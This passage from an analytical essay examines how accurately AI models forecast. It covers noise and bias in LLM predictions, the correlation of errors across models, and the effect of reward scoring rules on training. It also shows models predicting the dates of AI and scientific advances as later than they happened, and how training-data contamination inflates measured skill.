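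LEAP's panellists also forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI had matched the benchmark by July 2026, which is slightly short of beating it.

#### Less noise, but how much less error?

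Suppose an AI forecaster in the invented example had no noise but the same bias and underreaction as the people. Its mean squared error would be 100 + 36 + 144 = 280, almost the same as the 282.6 for the average of 25 people. Averaging a thousand runs would not reduce this error. But a consistent forecaster with a stable bias is easy to correct. In this example, a shift of 10 points and a multiplier of 1.67 would reduce the error to 144, the lowest possible.

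Real AI forecasters' predictions contain noise, and training affects how much. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of a language model with different scoring rules as rewards and applied the BIN model to the results. Rewarding a good log score reduced noise by a comparatively large amount, while rewarding a good Brier score mainly improved information and hardly affected noise. Two other rewards increased noise, which offset part of their gains from lower bias and better information.

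Combining models from different companies should also reduce noise, unless the models make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three models were effectively one forecaster with noise.

That conclusion is too strong, because a surprising outcome gives every forecaster a similar error. In the benchmark example, two people with independent noise have errors that correlate at 0.74, because they share 180 of the 244 units of variance between questions. Still, chance can't explain most of the models' errors. The models had Brier scores between 0.161 and 0.183, while the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on the same questions. The crowd had an advantage, though, because it could follow the news while the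 questions were open.

Averaging may help less as models improve. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of more capable models are more strongly correlated. It also describes an experiment in which taking the median of 30 answers from the same model greatly improved weak models but didn't help the strongest. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a contest to predict the success of new ventures, combining the best human with the best model did worse than the model alone. However, nobody could have been sure in advance which model would be best, and averaging doesn't require knowing that.

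A less accurate forecaster can also improve a combined forecast if it adds information the others lack. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines several AI forecasts and then recalibrates the result. On a set of heavily traded questions, the system was less accurate than market prices, but the two combined were more accurate than the prices alone.

#### Are AI forecasters slow about AI?

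Lower noise won't help much if AI systems have the same bias as people. Alexander writes that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September. If mathematicians confirm the solution, the squared error will be about 0.90. Some experts Alexander spoke to don't see a problem with the forecasts. One 5% event is weak evidence of bias, since such events should sometimes happen, but a run of errors in the same direction is stronger evidence.

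Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of predicted dates in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They took published advances from eight scientific fields and asked six models when each would become public. For advances that came after the models' training data ended, all six predicted dates that were too late on average.

| Model | Training data ends | Average lateness in months |
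| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 15.7 |
| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | 25.6 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | December 2023 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 35.9 |

Averaging the six models' predictions couldn't remove this error, because all six erred in the same direction. Part of the error comes from the choice of questions. Every advance in the test had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so if it predicted a date after that, the prediction could be at most about seven months too early, but it could be years too late. Even an unbiased forecaster's predictions would look too late on these questions. The choice of questions can't explain the whole result, though. GPT-4o's predictions were on average 31 months later than LLaMA 3.3's, and the two models' training data ended within two months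 of each other.

Wu and colleagues also asked about a milestone that hadn't happened yet. The best score on a version of OSWorld, the benchmark of computer tasks, was 79.6% in April 2026, and they asked the models when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted. Asking about a future milestone avoids the selection problem, but this was only one question.

People estimated the dates of 100 advances in AI more accurately than GPT-4o when both saw the same evidence. People scored 0.65 and GPT-4o scored 0.54, on a scale where 1 means the exact month. However, the people answered after many of the advances had happened. They skipped any they recognised, but they may still have had a better sense of how fast AI was moving.

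Correcting a model's late dates could make its probabilities worse, because a model that predicts dates too late can still give "yes" too high a probability. On Spiro's questions, all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points. On Wu and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.3 leaned towards "yes", while most of the others leaned towards "no".

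The bias also has to stay stable long enough for an analyst to measure it, and companies replace their models every few months. She could estimate a new model's bias immediately by asking it old questions, but its training data may contain the answers. Douven found that leading models appeared 35.8% better than small ones on his main set of questions, but only 8.9% better on those that resolved after all the models' training data ended. A correction fitted to questions whose answers were in the training data would be too small. The analyst therefore needs questions that resolve after training ends, and there may be few of them before the next model arrives.

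Better AI forecasters could still help measure chance, which analysts now estimate as whatever error is left over. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes two possibilities. If top humans are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI forecasters will level off at or slightly above the human level. If AI forecasters keep improving well beyond that level, some of the error attributed to chance came from evidence people had missed or misread.
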